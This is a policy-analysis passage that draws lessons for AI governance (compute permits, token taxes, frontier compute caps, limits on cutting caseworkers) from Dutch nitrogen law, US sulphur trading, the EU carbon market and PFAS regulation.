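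The government lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres an hour and, in 2021, wrote critical loads into law. Nitrogen deposition had to be below the critical load on 40% of nitrogen-sensitive habitat in protected sites by 2025, 50% by 2030 and 74% by 2035. The government also exempted large building projects from the limits, but the Council of State struck out that exemption in November 2022 (DutchNews.nl, *Setback for government as Council of State throws out new nitrogen rules*, 2022). The case concerned Porthos, a project to store carbon dioxide under the seabed, so a rule protecting habitats from nitrogen was delaying a measure against climate change.

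Companies could still use internal netting, which let them change a site without a new nature permit if the changes together did not raise deposition above the level already permitted. That level could include equipment that nobody had built. A factory with permission for three engines could build two, give up its claim to the third and install a new boiler instead. The nearby bog would then receive more nitrogen than before, even though the permitted total had not increased.

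The Council of State changed this on 18 December 2024. Stibbe's *Netherlands further locked in?* explains that officials may now consider netting only as part of a permit application, which must cover the whole site, including unchanged parts. The reductions must also take effect before the new emissions start. A company relying on an older environmental permission can count only what it has built, but unused capacity under a nature permit may still count if the company could lawfully build it. The ruling applies retroactively to activities begun since January 2020. Authorities may not act before 2030 against those who started before 2025 and had reason to think they needed no permit.

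A month later, Greenpeace won a case about the total nitrogen load rather than a particular permit. Rechtbank Den Haag found that the state was acting unlawfully by failing to stop the deterioration of protected nature, and that it would miss its 2025 target and very probably its 2030 target too. The court ordered the state to meet the 2030 target, giving priority to the most vulnerable habitats, or pay 10 million euros. RIVM's *Gevolgen uitspraak Greenpeace voor het doelbereik* (2025), a note from the national environmental institute, translates this priority into a second target of bringing 37% of the most urgent habitats below their critical loads.

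That penalty is small, at 0.05% of the 20 billion euros the cabinet agreed in June 2026 to spend on cutting nitrogen pollution, under a plan that includes special zones around 15 vulnerable areas (Pascoe, 2026, *Dutch cabinet agrees plan to slash nitrogen pollution levels*). The court's order probably matters more for its binding deadline than for the fine, and the state has appealed against it.

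### The position in late 2026

On 3 November 2026 the government sent parliament a bill that would replace the critical-load targets with emission targets for farming, industry and transport, to be met by 2035. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026) also announces a new exemption for small contributions from 1 July 2027. Before the exemption can start, parliament and the cabinet must finalise the targets and measures, and the cabinet must write into law the rules for the zones and for preventing regional increases. Two weeks later Nieuwe Oogst's *Kabinet stelt drie voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (2026) called these three hard conditions.

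This improves on 2015, when officials allocated room for more nitrogen based on measures they had not yet specified. But a measure can be final in law and still reduce nothing for years. According to Nieuws.nl's *Landsadvocaat* (2026), the state's own lawyers wrote that the plans offer a prospect of granting permits again, which is much weaker than certainty. Greenpeace does not expect the plans to help the state's appeal, according to Nieuwe Oogst's *Stikstofaanpak maakt hoger beroep tegen Greenpeace niet sterker* (2026). Nature Today's opinion piece *Het shifting beleidsbaseline-syndroom* (2026) criticizes the plans for the same faults as earlier failed plans, including too little reduction and poor monitoring.

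The other open dispute is over existing permits. The campaign group Mobilisation for the Environment has asked courts to withdraw the permits of about 130 farms, after provincial governments rejected its requests (Darroch, 2026, *Courts asked to shut 130 farms for breaching nitrogen limits*). In October the Council of State held a hearing, in a case about Schiphol airport, on whether authorities must be able to cut back permits they have already granted. The agriculture minister argued that they need not. Wösten, who advised the campaigners in the 2018 case, replies that nature cannot recover unless permits can be cut back, because the authorities have granted too many (Wösten, 2026, *27 oktober 10 uur, rechtszitting Raad van State*).

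### Is a critical load precise enough for one barn?

The government calls the critical load a moving target that leaves farmers uncertain. A technical objection is that neither the critical load nor the computer model is precise enough to justify refusing a permit because the dairy farmer's barn adds half a mole, or 7 grams, of nitrogen to a hectare. When scientists revise a critical load from 1,000 to 900 moles, the change is 200 times as large as the barn's contribution. The model that estimates that contribution also has errors. The proposed exemption, whose Dutch name means "calculation floor", is based on the idea that below some amount a model cannot reliably tie deposition on one hectare to one source.

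The objection holds for the barn's effect on a single hectare, but it is a much weaker argument against the limit. A heath that receives 1,600 moles is overloaded whether its critical load is 900, 1,000 or 1,100, so the uncertainty affects the outcome only at sites where deposition is close to the critical load. The barn's ammonia also lands somewhere, even if nobody can say on which hectare. If every office ignores contributions too small to model, the total grows by the sum of what they ignored, as it did in the lake with 400 pipes.

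Emission targets avoid part of the difficulty, because a farmer can control how much nitrogen leaves the barn but not how much lands on the heath. The government rejected a general emission target in 2021, however, on the grounds, quoted by Rechtbank Den Haag, that it gives too little control over the places where nitrogen does damage. A kilogram emitted beside a bog does more harm there than one emitted at the other end of the country. The zones in the 2026 plan partly address this, because farmers near vulnerable sites would have to cut more, and each sector would still know how much it has to cut.

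A calculation floor could also be defensible if someone subtracted the total nitrogen expected from all exempt projects from the site's budget in advance, as the 2015 programme tried to do. But an overloaded site has no budget until real reductions create one. Article 6(3) is EU law, so officials must still ask what each site can bear even if a Dutch statute drops the critical-load targets.

### Approving AI on a promise

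The Dutch programme raises the question of whether people who approve AI systems may count safeguards that do not exist yet. In the benefits ministry example, a supplier might offer software that decides claims without a caseworker. The supplier admits that the software sometimes invents grounds for refusal, but promises that better training will correct this within a year.

There is reason to doubt such promises. The supplier can measure how often the software invents grounds today, but next year's error rate is a forecast, like the reductions Dutch officials counted in advance. The Council of State's objection about hectares also applies, because a supplier may prove that training has reduced bad refusals in its own tests without proving a reduction in an office with different claims and claimants.

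A regulator who followed the Dutch rule could still give credit for a safeguard already in use. For example, if a second program checked each refusal against the claimant's file, the regulator could count the errors that program had caught in a setting like the ministry's. The regulator would give no credit for training planned for next year until the supplier had done it and someone had tested the result.

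The Dutch standard of proof would be harder to borrow. If a regulator had to be free of reasonable scientific doubt about every safeguard, hardly any AI system could be used in decisions about people, and some safeguards only improve through use. But the rule about timing doesn't depend on that standard, so a regulator could accept some doubt and still insist that the safeguard be in place first. Where mistakes are easy to reverse, two offices could try the software with caseworkers checking every refusal, while the other 48 wait for the results. The regulator should demand much stronger evidence before even a trial if mistakes are hard to reverse, as when a refusal makes someone lose their home.

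Better-behaved software would not by itself prevent the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because offices can come to depend even on software that makes no mistakes. The promise to be wary of here is to restore human capacity later. For example, a ministry might cut 200 caseworkers now and promise to train a reserve of 200 by 2029. Under the Dutch rule, it would have to train the reserve before making the cuts. It could not count vacant posts as part of that reserve, just as a factory should not be able to count an engine it never built. If the law already required a person to review every refusal, the ministry could not offer those reviews as compensation for the cuts.

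### When the limit comes late

By the time the Dutch courts enforced the limit strictly, most sensitive sites were far above it. A strict rule on new projects does little for these sites. If the office refuses every new barn, the heath still receives 1,600 moles, because the farms responsible for that load keep their permits. The burden falls on newcomers, including people who want to build houses and would add very little nitrogen. Reducing the total requires buying out or restricting existing farms, which is why the cost has reached 20 billion euros.

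A late limit on automation would have the same effect. Suppose 45 of the ministry's 50 offices have halved their staff from 40 caseworkers to 20, and five offices have kept all 40. That leaves 1,100 of the original 2,000 caseworkers. Parliament then decides the country needs at least 1,400 people who can judge a claim unaided, and it forbids further cuts. The ban restricts the five offices that did nothing to cause the shortage, and the total remains 300 short. To close the gap, the other 45 would have to recruit and train about seven people each, with few experienced caseworkers left to teach them.

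If parliament had set the same minimum at the start, the offices could have cut 600 posts in total. Parliament could have allowed each office 12 cuts, or let offices trade them as firms trade emission permits. It could also have required offices to slow their cuts well before they reached that limit. The warning levels in British Columbia failed to slow companies down because they only required them to file more reports.

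An early limit has to rest on weaker evidence. Ecologists have tested how heather responds to nitrogen, but nobody has comparable evidence that a country needs 1,400 caseworkers rather than 1,200. Parliament would be acting in the spirit of the precautionary principle if it set a limit anyway, but it might forbid some useful automation for no benefit. It could reduce that risk by calling the first figure provisional and revising it, as scientists do with critical loads.

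Revision only works if it applies to those who already have permission. Dutch livestock permits don't expire, and the authorities are now arguing in court over whether they can revoke any of them. Software changes much faster than barns do, so the ministry could grant each approval for two years at a time and check how many caseworkers remain before renewing it.

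## Sulphur and carbon markets, and the proposals for compute permits

A limit on total pollution does not determine who may pollute. Dutch officials gave room for nitrogen to projects that applied for permits, but this did not show which farms could cut their emissions most cheaply. Under cap and trade, a government fixes the total, divides it into permits and lets firms buy and sell them. The United States began using this method against acid rain in 1995, and the European Union has used it for carbon dioxide since 2005. Several recent proposals would apply it, or a related tax, to the computing used for AI.

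### How trading lowers the cost of a cap

Suppose two power companies each emit 60 tonnes of a pollutant, and the government wants to cut the total from 120 tonnes to 80. Each company removes its cheapest tonnes first, so every further tonne costs more. Once company A has cut q tonnes, the next one costs it about 10q dollars, which economists call its marginal abatement cost. Company B's plants are harder to clean, so its marginal abatement cost is 30q dollars. Adding up the cost of every tonne gives a total of 5q² dollars for A and 15q² for B.

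| | Equal cuts | Cuts after trading |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20 tonnes for $2,000 | 30 tonnes for $4,500 |
| Company B | 20 tonnes for $6,000 | 10 tonnes for $1,500 |
| Total | 40 tonnes for $8,000 | 40 tonnes for $6,000 |

With equal cuts, the last tonne cut costs A $200 and B $600, so both gain if A cuts a little more and sells B a permit. They stop trading when the next tonne would cost each $300, which becomes the price of a permit. If each started with 40 free permits, A sells ten for $3,000. This lowers A's net cost from $2,000 to $1,500 and B's from $6,000 to $4,500.

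The government never has to find out either company's costs. In *Climate Liberalism and Decarbonization*, the legal scholar Adler (2025) considers it a central weakness of conventional regulation that officials cannot gather enough information to write good instructions for thousands of different firms. He would therefore rely more on a carbon price and less on detailed rules.

A tax of $300 a tonne would produce the same cuts, because each company would clean up until the next tonne cost more than the tax. The tax and the cap give different results if the government misjudges the costs. If cutting were twice as expensive as expected, the companies would cut only 15 and 5 tonnes under the tax, half the 40-tonne target. The cap would still deliver the full 40 tonnes, but the permit price would double to $600. A cap is therefore safer where the harm has a dangerous threshold, as in the invented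 lake.

Both methods assume that a tonne from A does the same harm as a tonne from B.

### The sulphur market

American power companies caused much of the country's acid rain while complying with 1970s government limits on sulphur dioxide in local air. To meet the limits, they built more than 400 tall chimneys. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, recount that these sent the gas high into the atmosphere, from which it fell as acid rain, snow or particles up to hundreds of miles downwind. The chimneys improved the air near the plants but damaged forests and lakes further away.

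In 1990 Congress set a national cap on sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. The cap applied to the 263 most polluting generating units from 1995 and to about 3,200 units from 2000. The larger group could emit a total of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. The government gave the permits away, mostly in proportion to the fuel each plant had burned in the mid-1980s, and companies could save unused permits for later years. Instruments measured emissions continuously. A company that emitted more than its permits covered had to pay $2,000 for each excess ton, several times the usual price of a permit. Compliance was nearly 100%.

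Emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal plants generated 25% more electricity. They fell to the level of the cap in 2007 and to 5.1 million tons by 2010. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Acid Rain Program Results* page puts the reduction so far at over 95%, though the agency also credits later rules and changes in the energy sector. The amount of sulphate falling in rain and snow has dropped by more than 70%, and far fewer monitored lakes and streams now receive more acid than their critical load.

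Congress set the cap at roughly the point beyond which further cuts would become much more expensive, according to Schmalensee and Stavins, and did not base it on what lakes could bear. The lakes were slow to recover. By 2012 economists valued the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from people breathing fewer fine particles, an effect nobody had planned for.

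It is less certain how much of this success was due to trading. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates that the programme cost 15% to 90% less than conventional rules would have. But about a third of the early reductions came from railway deregulation, which had made it cheap to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) compared the costs of 761 generating units in 2002 with what they would have been under a uniform emission standard. They found savings of about $200 million, well below earlier forecasts of $784 million or more a year, although they consider their figure a lower bound.

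The evidence on local pollution also depends on what trading is compared with. Schmalensee and Stavins report that trading created no significant hot spots, and USGS's *Results of the acid rain program* (2005) also records no significant geographic shifts in emissions. Chan and colleagues compared trading with a scenario in which every plant emitted only what its own permits allowed. They found that trading had raised health damage by $2.1 billion in 2002, because plants in thinly populated western areas transferred permits to plants in the Midwest and East, where more people were exposed to the pollution.

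These findings are compatible, since $2.1 billion was only 1.8% of the total damage. Chan and colleagues also warn against subtracting the $2.1 billion from the $200 million in savings, because the two figures cover different sets of plants. But a ton required one permit everywhere, even though it did more harm in some places than in others. Schmalensee and Stavins mention a possible remedy in which the exchange rate is based on damage, so that a plant upwind of a city needs more permits per ton than a plant in the desert.

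### A cap that the agency could not tighten

By the late 1990s it was clear that fine particles did enough damage to justify a lower cap, and officials could see every day from the permit price how cheap further cuts would be. But Congress had not given the EPA any power to change the cap.

President George W. Bush proposed a law to lower the cap, but it failed in committee in 2005. The EPA then tried to use another part of the Clean Air Act to make plants in many eastern states hand over three permits per ton instead of one. The auction price rose from $273 in 2004 to $703 in 2005 as companies expected permits to become scarce. Several states and utilities sued, and in July 2008 the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because the Act obliges each state to prevent emissions that spoil the air in another, and unlimited trading between states could not ensure this. The price of a permit fell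 from $315 to $115 in one day. Later rules restricted trading across state lines, and by 2012 a permit cost 56 cents.

Pollution continued to fall because the new rules set limits for each state. The market failed because Congress had fixed the total too rigidly and the permits did not account for where the pollution landed.

### Europe's carbon market

Carbon dioxide suits a permit market better than sulphur does, because a tonne warms the climate equally whether it is emitted in Athens or Oslo. The European Union's problem was the size of its cap. If the two power companies emit 120 tonnes and the government issues 130 permits, neither has to cut anything and a permit is worth nothing. Something similar happened after the EU market opened in 2005. The economist Christoph writes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) that the authorities issued too many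 permits, prices crashed and critics declared the experiment dead. Permits from the first trading period could not be carried over into the next, and by the end of 2007 they were almost worthless.

Regulators then tightened the cap, and since 2019 a reserve has automatically held back permits from auction when too many are in circulation. Christoph puts the fall in covered emissions at roughly 47%. As with sulphur, the market caused only part of the fall, since recessions and cheaper wind and solar power also reduced emissions. Still, the EU could correct a badly set cap, which the EPA lacked the power to do.

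The EU has also given away many permits, partly to prevent carbon leakage, in which factories move to countries with laxer rules. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) explains the usual formula, called benchmarking. If efficient steelmakers emit 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, a company that makes 1,000 tonnes of steel gets 1,500 permits. If it emits only 1,400 tonnes, it can sell the other 100 permits. A company that makes more steel gets more permits, so it has less reason to move abroad.

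### Permits for training, weighted by risk

A compute permit would limit the computation used to train or run AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplications. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compute is an attractive target for regulators because training an advanced model requires large amounts of it, developers can estimate the amount beforehand, and outsiders can verify it afterwards.

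Laws already use compute, but only as a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. In the United States, an order by President Biden required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. These thresholds determine who has extra duties but do not limit total compute. A hundred models just below the EU threshold would avoid the presumption, just as the lake's 400 pipes needed no permit. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the thresholds also apply to developers and do little to determine who may use the finished model.

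Christoph, writing for the World Economic Forum in February 2026, proposed that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so that strong safeguards reduced the number of permits it needed. Random audits and rising penalties would make compliance cheaper than evasion. Permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in poorer countries.

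Christoph gives no figures for the multiplier, so the ones in this example are invented. Each permit covers 10²⁵ FLOP, and two developers each want to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 100 permits without the multiplier. The first developer has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits. The second has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 150. At $1 million a permit, the second pays $70 million more for the same amount of training.

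Suppose the second developer could lower its multiplier to 1.0 by spending $30 million on security and testing. It would need 50 fewer permits and save $50 million on them, so the investment would be profitable. If permits cost only $500,000 each, it would save $25 million on them and lose money by investing. The incentive to improve safety therefore depends on permits being scarce, and a regulator that issued too many, as the EU did at first, would remove it.

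The multiplier also means that the permits no longer cap a fixed amount of compute. If every developer has a multiplier of 1.5, the 300 permits cover 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training. If every developer has 0.8, they cover almost twice as much. This would be sensible if the safeguards cut risk by the same proportion, but nobody has measured whether they do. Christoph prefers limits on compute to rules about a model's abilities because compute is a physical quantity and involves no subjective judgment. But setting the multiplier does require subjective judgment, and tens of millions of dollars would depend on each evaluation.

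Christoph replies that bank regulators face the same trade-off. They require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans, although the risk weights are estimates and banks try to game them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) extends the parallel with banking. It would multiply a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the system acts and one for how widely people have connected it to other systems. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, with factors of 0.5 and 0.2, would count as 10²⁵ FLOP. A coordinator would recalculate the figure whenever the system's reach changed.

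Including reach makes this measure more relevant to human control than compute alone. However, the autonomy factor is relative to the most autonomous system in the sector so far. If a competitor releases a more autonomous one, the score of every existing system falls, even though those systems haven't changed. The proposal presents this as an advantage because the scale keeps up with the technology, but for cumulative harm it means the formula has a shifting baseline.

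### A market in running models

The market Bornstein and Bedi propose covers only inference, the computing a model does each time it answers a user. They exclude training because they fear that a cap on it would damage research. They aim to save energy and to help smaller companies and universities compete. They do not offer the market as a safety measure, though they argue that more competition would prevent a handful of companies from gaining unchecked power.

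One proposal for compute permits adapts the benchmarking formula used for European steelmakers. A company's allowance is A = O × B × C, where O is how much computing it does, B is the electricity an efficient company needs per operation, and C is a factor that regulators can raise for clean energy or lower for past violations. If the company uses E units of electricity per operation, its allowance covers F = A/E operations.

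Suppose that two companies each perform 1,000 units of computing, and that B and C are both 1. Each gets an allowance of 1,000. The first company needs 0.8 units of power per unit of computing, so it uses 800 and can sell 200 permits. The second needs 1.25, so it uses 1,250 and must buy 250. Only 200 permits are for sale, so the companies can't both carry on as before, and the second has a reason to buy better chips or run its models more efficiently.

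Bornstein and Bedi also prove that, in their model, companies compute less when they must buy permits. A company's errors are proportional to 1/xᵏ, where x is the amount of computing it uses, in FLOP, and k describes how quickly errors fall as x grows. Each unit of computing costs a dollars, and a permit for it costs another b dollars. The company does best by using (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) units without the permit market and (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)) with it. If k is 1, a is 0.01 and b is 0.03, the market halves computing from 10 units to 5.

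The mathematics is correct, but it assumes the company's allowance is fixed. Under the proposal's formula, a company that computes more gets a larger allowance, which weakens its incentive to compute less. If all companies doubled their computing while the benchmark became 10% stricter, the total allowance would grow by 80%. The system therefore rewards efficiency without capping the total allowance. Efficiency also makes AI cheaper, so the market could speed up automation even while reducing the electricity used per answer.

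### Taxing tokens instead

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend research on a token tax, a surcharge on the use of a model at the point of sale. With a 10% tax, a provider that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer lives. Countries without AI companies or data centres would therefore also receive revenue.

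The companies that run the data centres would check the number of tokens. Where they could not verify it, the tax office would charge a typical rate for that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods still need research. Organisations that run a downloaded model on their own machines would be even harder to tax, because they buy no tokens. For these, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and hardware that can report how its owner uses it.

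They prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP because a FLOP tax shrinks as software becomes more efficient. If a developer halves the computing needed to code a website, the tax also halves, although the software displaces just as much paid work. They argue that a token tax would stay the same. But a tax set as a percentage of the bill stays the same only if the price does, and developers facing competition tend to pass such savings on to customers. A fixed charge per token would solve this, though the number of tokens in the same sentence varies between languages and models.

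Irwin and colleagues present the token tax partly as a response to gradual disempowerment, because it would replace some of the revenue that governments lose when wages shrink. However, it would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a firm that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax on the software. The revenue could also worsen disempowerment by making governments less dependent on their citizens, as oil revenue does in rentier states. Irwin and colleagues recognise this danger and conclude that countries should pass such taxes early, while governments still have reasons to listen to voters.

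### Limits on the most capable models

Other proposals would restrict the most advanced AI directly. *Keep the Future Human* calls for a hard cap on the computation that goes into any neural network and a limit on the rate of that computation. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe how governments could enforce such a cap through chips that block training beyond a set amount, registers of chip owners, and controls on chip production and export. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers that accept government oversight be allowed to train the largest models.

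After more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help make it possible to slow development deliberately, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several options for doing so. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their compute only to serve customers. A longer-lasting version would require each company to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The publication requirement would remove most of the incentive to disguise other research as safety work, because competitors would benefit from the results too. Another option would bar companies from using any model less than about nine months old to develop new AI.

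These are shares of each company's compute, so if a company doubled its data centres, the amount of compute in its 5% would double too. The AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors measure how fast capabilities were growing, and let the government adjust the shares. In the long term, it would prefer a ceiling on risk, for example less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. It admits that such estimates are subjective and easier for a hostile government to abuse than a limit on compute, which would affect all leading companies alike.

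The 70% rule has a drawback for the slower kind of harm. It sets a minimum on the use of AI, so it is poorly suited to preventing dependence on AI. The rule addresses what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk by requiring companies to supply more of the current generation of models to everyone else, which holds back the next generation. Ministries and firms might get cheap AI sooner and cut staff faster. But the models they bought would improve more slowly, giving societies more time to adapt. Which effect would be larger is unknown.

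### Why compute is harder to cap than sulphur

A ton of sulphur dioxide from the same chimney did about as much damage in 2007 as in 1995, but a given amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of 2.5 times as much training after one year and 16 times as much after three. A regulator would have to cut the cap by 60% a year to hold capability constant.

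That estimate is now old. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Part of that decline comes from cheaper chips, so the compute required has probably fallen more slowly than the cost. Even the older rate is far faster than anything pollution markets have had to handle. The United States took more than two decades to halve its power plants' sulphur emissions from the 1980 level.

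Efficiency gains also make it risky to let developers save compute permits, although saving permits was useful in the sulphur market. Companies that saved sulphur permits had cut their emissions early, which was good for people's lungs. A developer that saved compute permits for three years could use them to train a far more capable model than it could have trained at the start. Compute permits should therefore expire quickly or lose value each year.

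Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, lowering it when a model reaches a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Such revisions need not face the legal obstacle that the EPA did, since the European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote in parliament. But the panel would need reliable tests of capability, and a main reason for counting compute was that such tests are unreliable. Al Ramiah and colleagues answer that a test can be good enough for adjusting the limit even if it isn't good enough to replace it.

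*Domestic frontier AI regulation* instead expects its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to rise over time, so that it keeps applying to only a few companies. This would save small developers a lot of paperwork, but it could also gradually end oversight of models as capable as those that once required it.

Training compute also leaves out much of what makes a system capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that many changes made after training improve a system as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), capability also depends on the software that developers build around a model and the computing power they use to run it. Small models can also be dangerous. When researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a tool for designing medicines, it generated tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under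 six hours.

Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below a threshold, which is the segmentation that American courts tried to prevent under NEPA. The AI Act partly closes this gap by counting fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data together with the main training run. A cap on all compute would close more of it, because two half-sized runs use as many permits as one large run. But the regulator would have to measure every run, however small, and Christoph warns that such monitoring could become surveillance of private innovation.

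Companies could also avoid a permit scheme by moving abroad. Unlike a power plant, which has to stay connected to its customers, a data centre can serve them from another continent. Bornstein and Bedi would give permits away free to discourage companies from leaving, and a token tax would depend on where the customer is rather than where the machine is. Neither measure helps much against a rival country that trains its own models. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American developers stopped, Chinese ones would need about a year to catch up, so a national limit would not gain much more time than that without an international agreement.

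### Who would buy the permits?

The slow loss of human control poses a larger difficulty for compute permits, because it depends on where people use AI, and even very large changes in that use require little compute. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average exchange with a large model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Suppose the benefits ministry from earlier sections handles a million claims a year, and its software needs 100 such exchanges per claim. The software would use 8 × 10²² FLOP a year, less than a thousandth of one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even software that needed 100 times as much would use less than a tenth of that training run's compute. A regulator who tracked only compute could therefore miss the loss of half the country's caseworkers.

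Trading might make this worse. Christoph counts it as an advantage that a market sends scarce compute to its highest-value uses, but value here means what someone will pay. If a caseworker costs the ministry $60,000 a year and software that does the same work costs $2,000, the software would still be far cheaper if permits tripled its cost. A pensioner who pays $20 a month for help with official letters would have to pay $60, and might give it up. The cap would reduce the total use of AI but would hardly discourage employers from replacing staff, because they save enough on wages to outbid almost everyone else.

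Christoph answers such objections by saying that compute is not harm, that permits would be only one layer among evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses, and that imperfect pricing is better than none. The last claim is persuasive for sulphur, because even a crude price reduced emissions, and lower emissions meant less damage. It is also plausible for training the most capable models, if the aim is to gain time and someone keeps lowering the cap. It is much weaker for preserving human control, since a compute price might discourage harmless uses first.

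*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives compute a smaller role. It says that training compute predicts risk poorly because it does not reflect how people distribute and adopt a model, and that regulators should use it, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve closer attention. Most of the objections do not apply to that use, because a filter does not need to be proportional to harm, and its threshold only has to be low enough to catch the models that matter.

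If the protected interest is the ministry's ability to decide claims, trading permits to cut caseworkers would protect it more directly. In the earlier example, a national minimum of 1,400 caseworkers allowed each of the 50 offices to cut 12. Parliament could issue permits for these cuts and let the offices trade them. An office where many people were about to retire could buy permits from one whose staff wanted to stay, and the national minimum would hold regardless of changes in the software's efficiency.

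Without further rules, however, 15 offices could buy 40 permits each and dismiss all their caseworkers. The country would still have its 1,400 caseworkers, but none in those 15 regions, a worse concentration than any the sulphur market produced. Under the Acid Rain Program, state and local limits on each plant still applied however many permits its owner bought, which guarded against such outcomes. A minimum of 20 caseworkers in every office would provide the same safeguard.

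## The precautionary principle and persistent chemicals (PFAS)

Congress could cap sulphur dioxide because scientists had a fair idea of the damage it did, and Dutch officials know roughly how much nitrogen a heath can bear. When a company starts to sell a new chemical, usually nobody has a comparable estimate. Environmental law's main answer is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. The European Union is now deciding how far to apply the principle to PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a group of thousands of synthetic chemicals that hardly break down.

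### Three rules under one name

The best-known statement of the principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

This wording removes only one excuse for waiting. A government may still decide that a measure costs too much, or that the threat is not serious. Lawyers and campaigners often mean something stronger by precaution, and people who argue about the principle are often arguing about different rules:

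| Version | What it requires | What it means for an untested PFAS |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty does not excuse inaction | Officials may not cite missing proof as their reason to wait | They may restrict it, or decline to because of the cost |
| Uncertainty justifies action | Officials should act on a plausible threat | They should restrict it in some way while research continues |
| The proponent must prove safety | The maker may not sell until it has shown that the product is safe | Nobody may sell it yet |

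Most countries already apply the strictest version of the precautionary principle to medicines, which companies cannot sell before clinical trials. But companies have usually been able to sell an industrial chemical until somebody showed that it did harm.

### A stock that keeps growing

PFAS contain carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry, according to the European Commission's *PFAS pollution*. These bonds make PFAS useful in non-stick pans and rain jackets, but also slow to break down, so what a factory releases this year adds to nearly everything it released before.

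Suppose a factory releases one kilogram of a substance a year into a lake with no outflow. If half of the substance in the lake breaks down each year, the amount levels off at 2 kilograms, because the lake then loses as much as it gains. If only 1% breaks down each year, the amount reaches 33 kilograms after forty years and eventually levels off at 100. In general, the amount levels off at E/d, where E is the yearly release and d is the share that breaks down each year.

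Now suppose scientists discover in year forty that the substance is harmful, and the factory stops releasing it immediately. Five years later, hardly any of the short-lived substance is left, but the lake still holds 31 kilograms of the persistent one, which takes about 69 years to fall by half. A late warning is therefore still useful for the short-lived substance, but much less useful for the persistent one.

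The same formula shows why a yearly cap works poorly here. If the lake can tolerate a stock of 10 kilograms, the factory could safely release 5 kilograms a year of the short-lived substance but only 100 grams of the persistent one. If a substance never broke down, any fixed yearly release would eventually push the stock past that limit.

Limits on single products also don't cap total intake, so a week's groceries could all be legal and together contain far more PFAS than toxicologists consider tolerable. EU law sets maximum levels for some PFAS in certain foods, but at those levels a person could exceed the tolerable weekly intake by eating 7 grams of anchovies, 39 grams of wild salmon or three eggs, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Race to defuse EU forever chemicals 'bomb'* (2026).

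### Who knew, and when

Companies have made PFAS since the 1940s. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts that around 1961, toxicologists at the American company DuPont realised that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company later found evidence of links to birth defects and prostate cancer, and suppressed it. In 1998 another manufacturer, 3M, told American regulators that it had found one of these chemicals in the blood of the general population. Two years later, 3M announced that it would stop making the chemical.

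Authorities in the EU began monitoring PFAS in food in 2010. Studies over the past decade have shown that exposure can cause cancer and impair fertility. Other research has linked exposure to weaker responses to some vaccines and higher cholesterol.

For decades, regulators who waited for proof were waiting for information that a company already had. This weakens the usual case for waiting, which assumes that evidence will emerge with time, because the people best placed to find the evidence had the strongest reason to withhold it.

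### One substance at a time

The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), an audit of EU policy since 2020, puts the number of PFAS at about 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. The EU takes five years on average to restrict one. If officials worked on twenty at a time, restricting those now in use would take 350 years.

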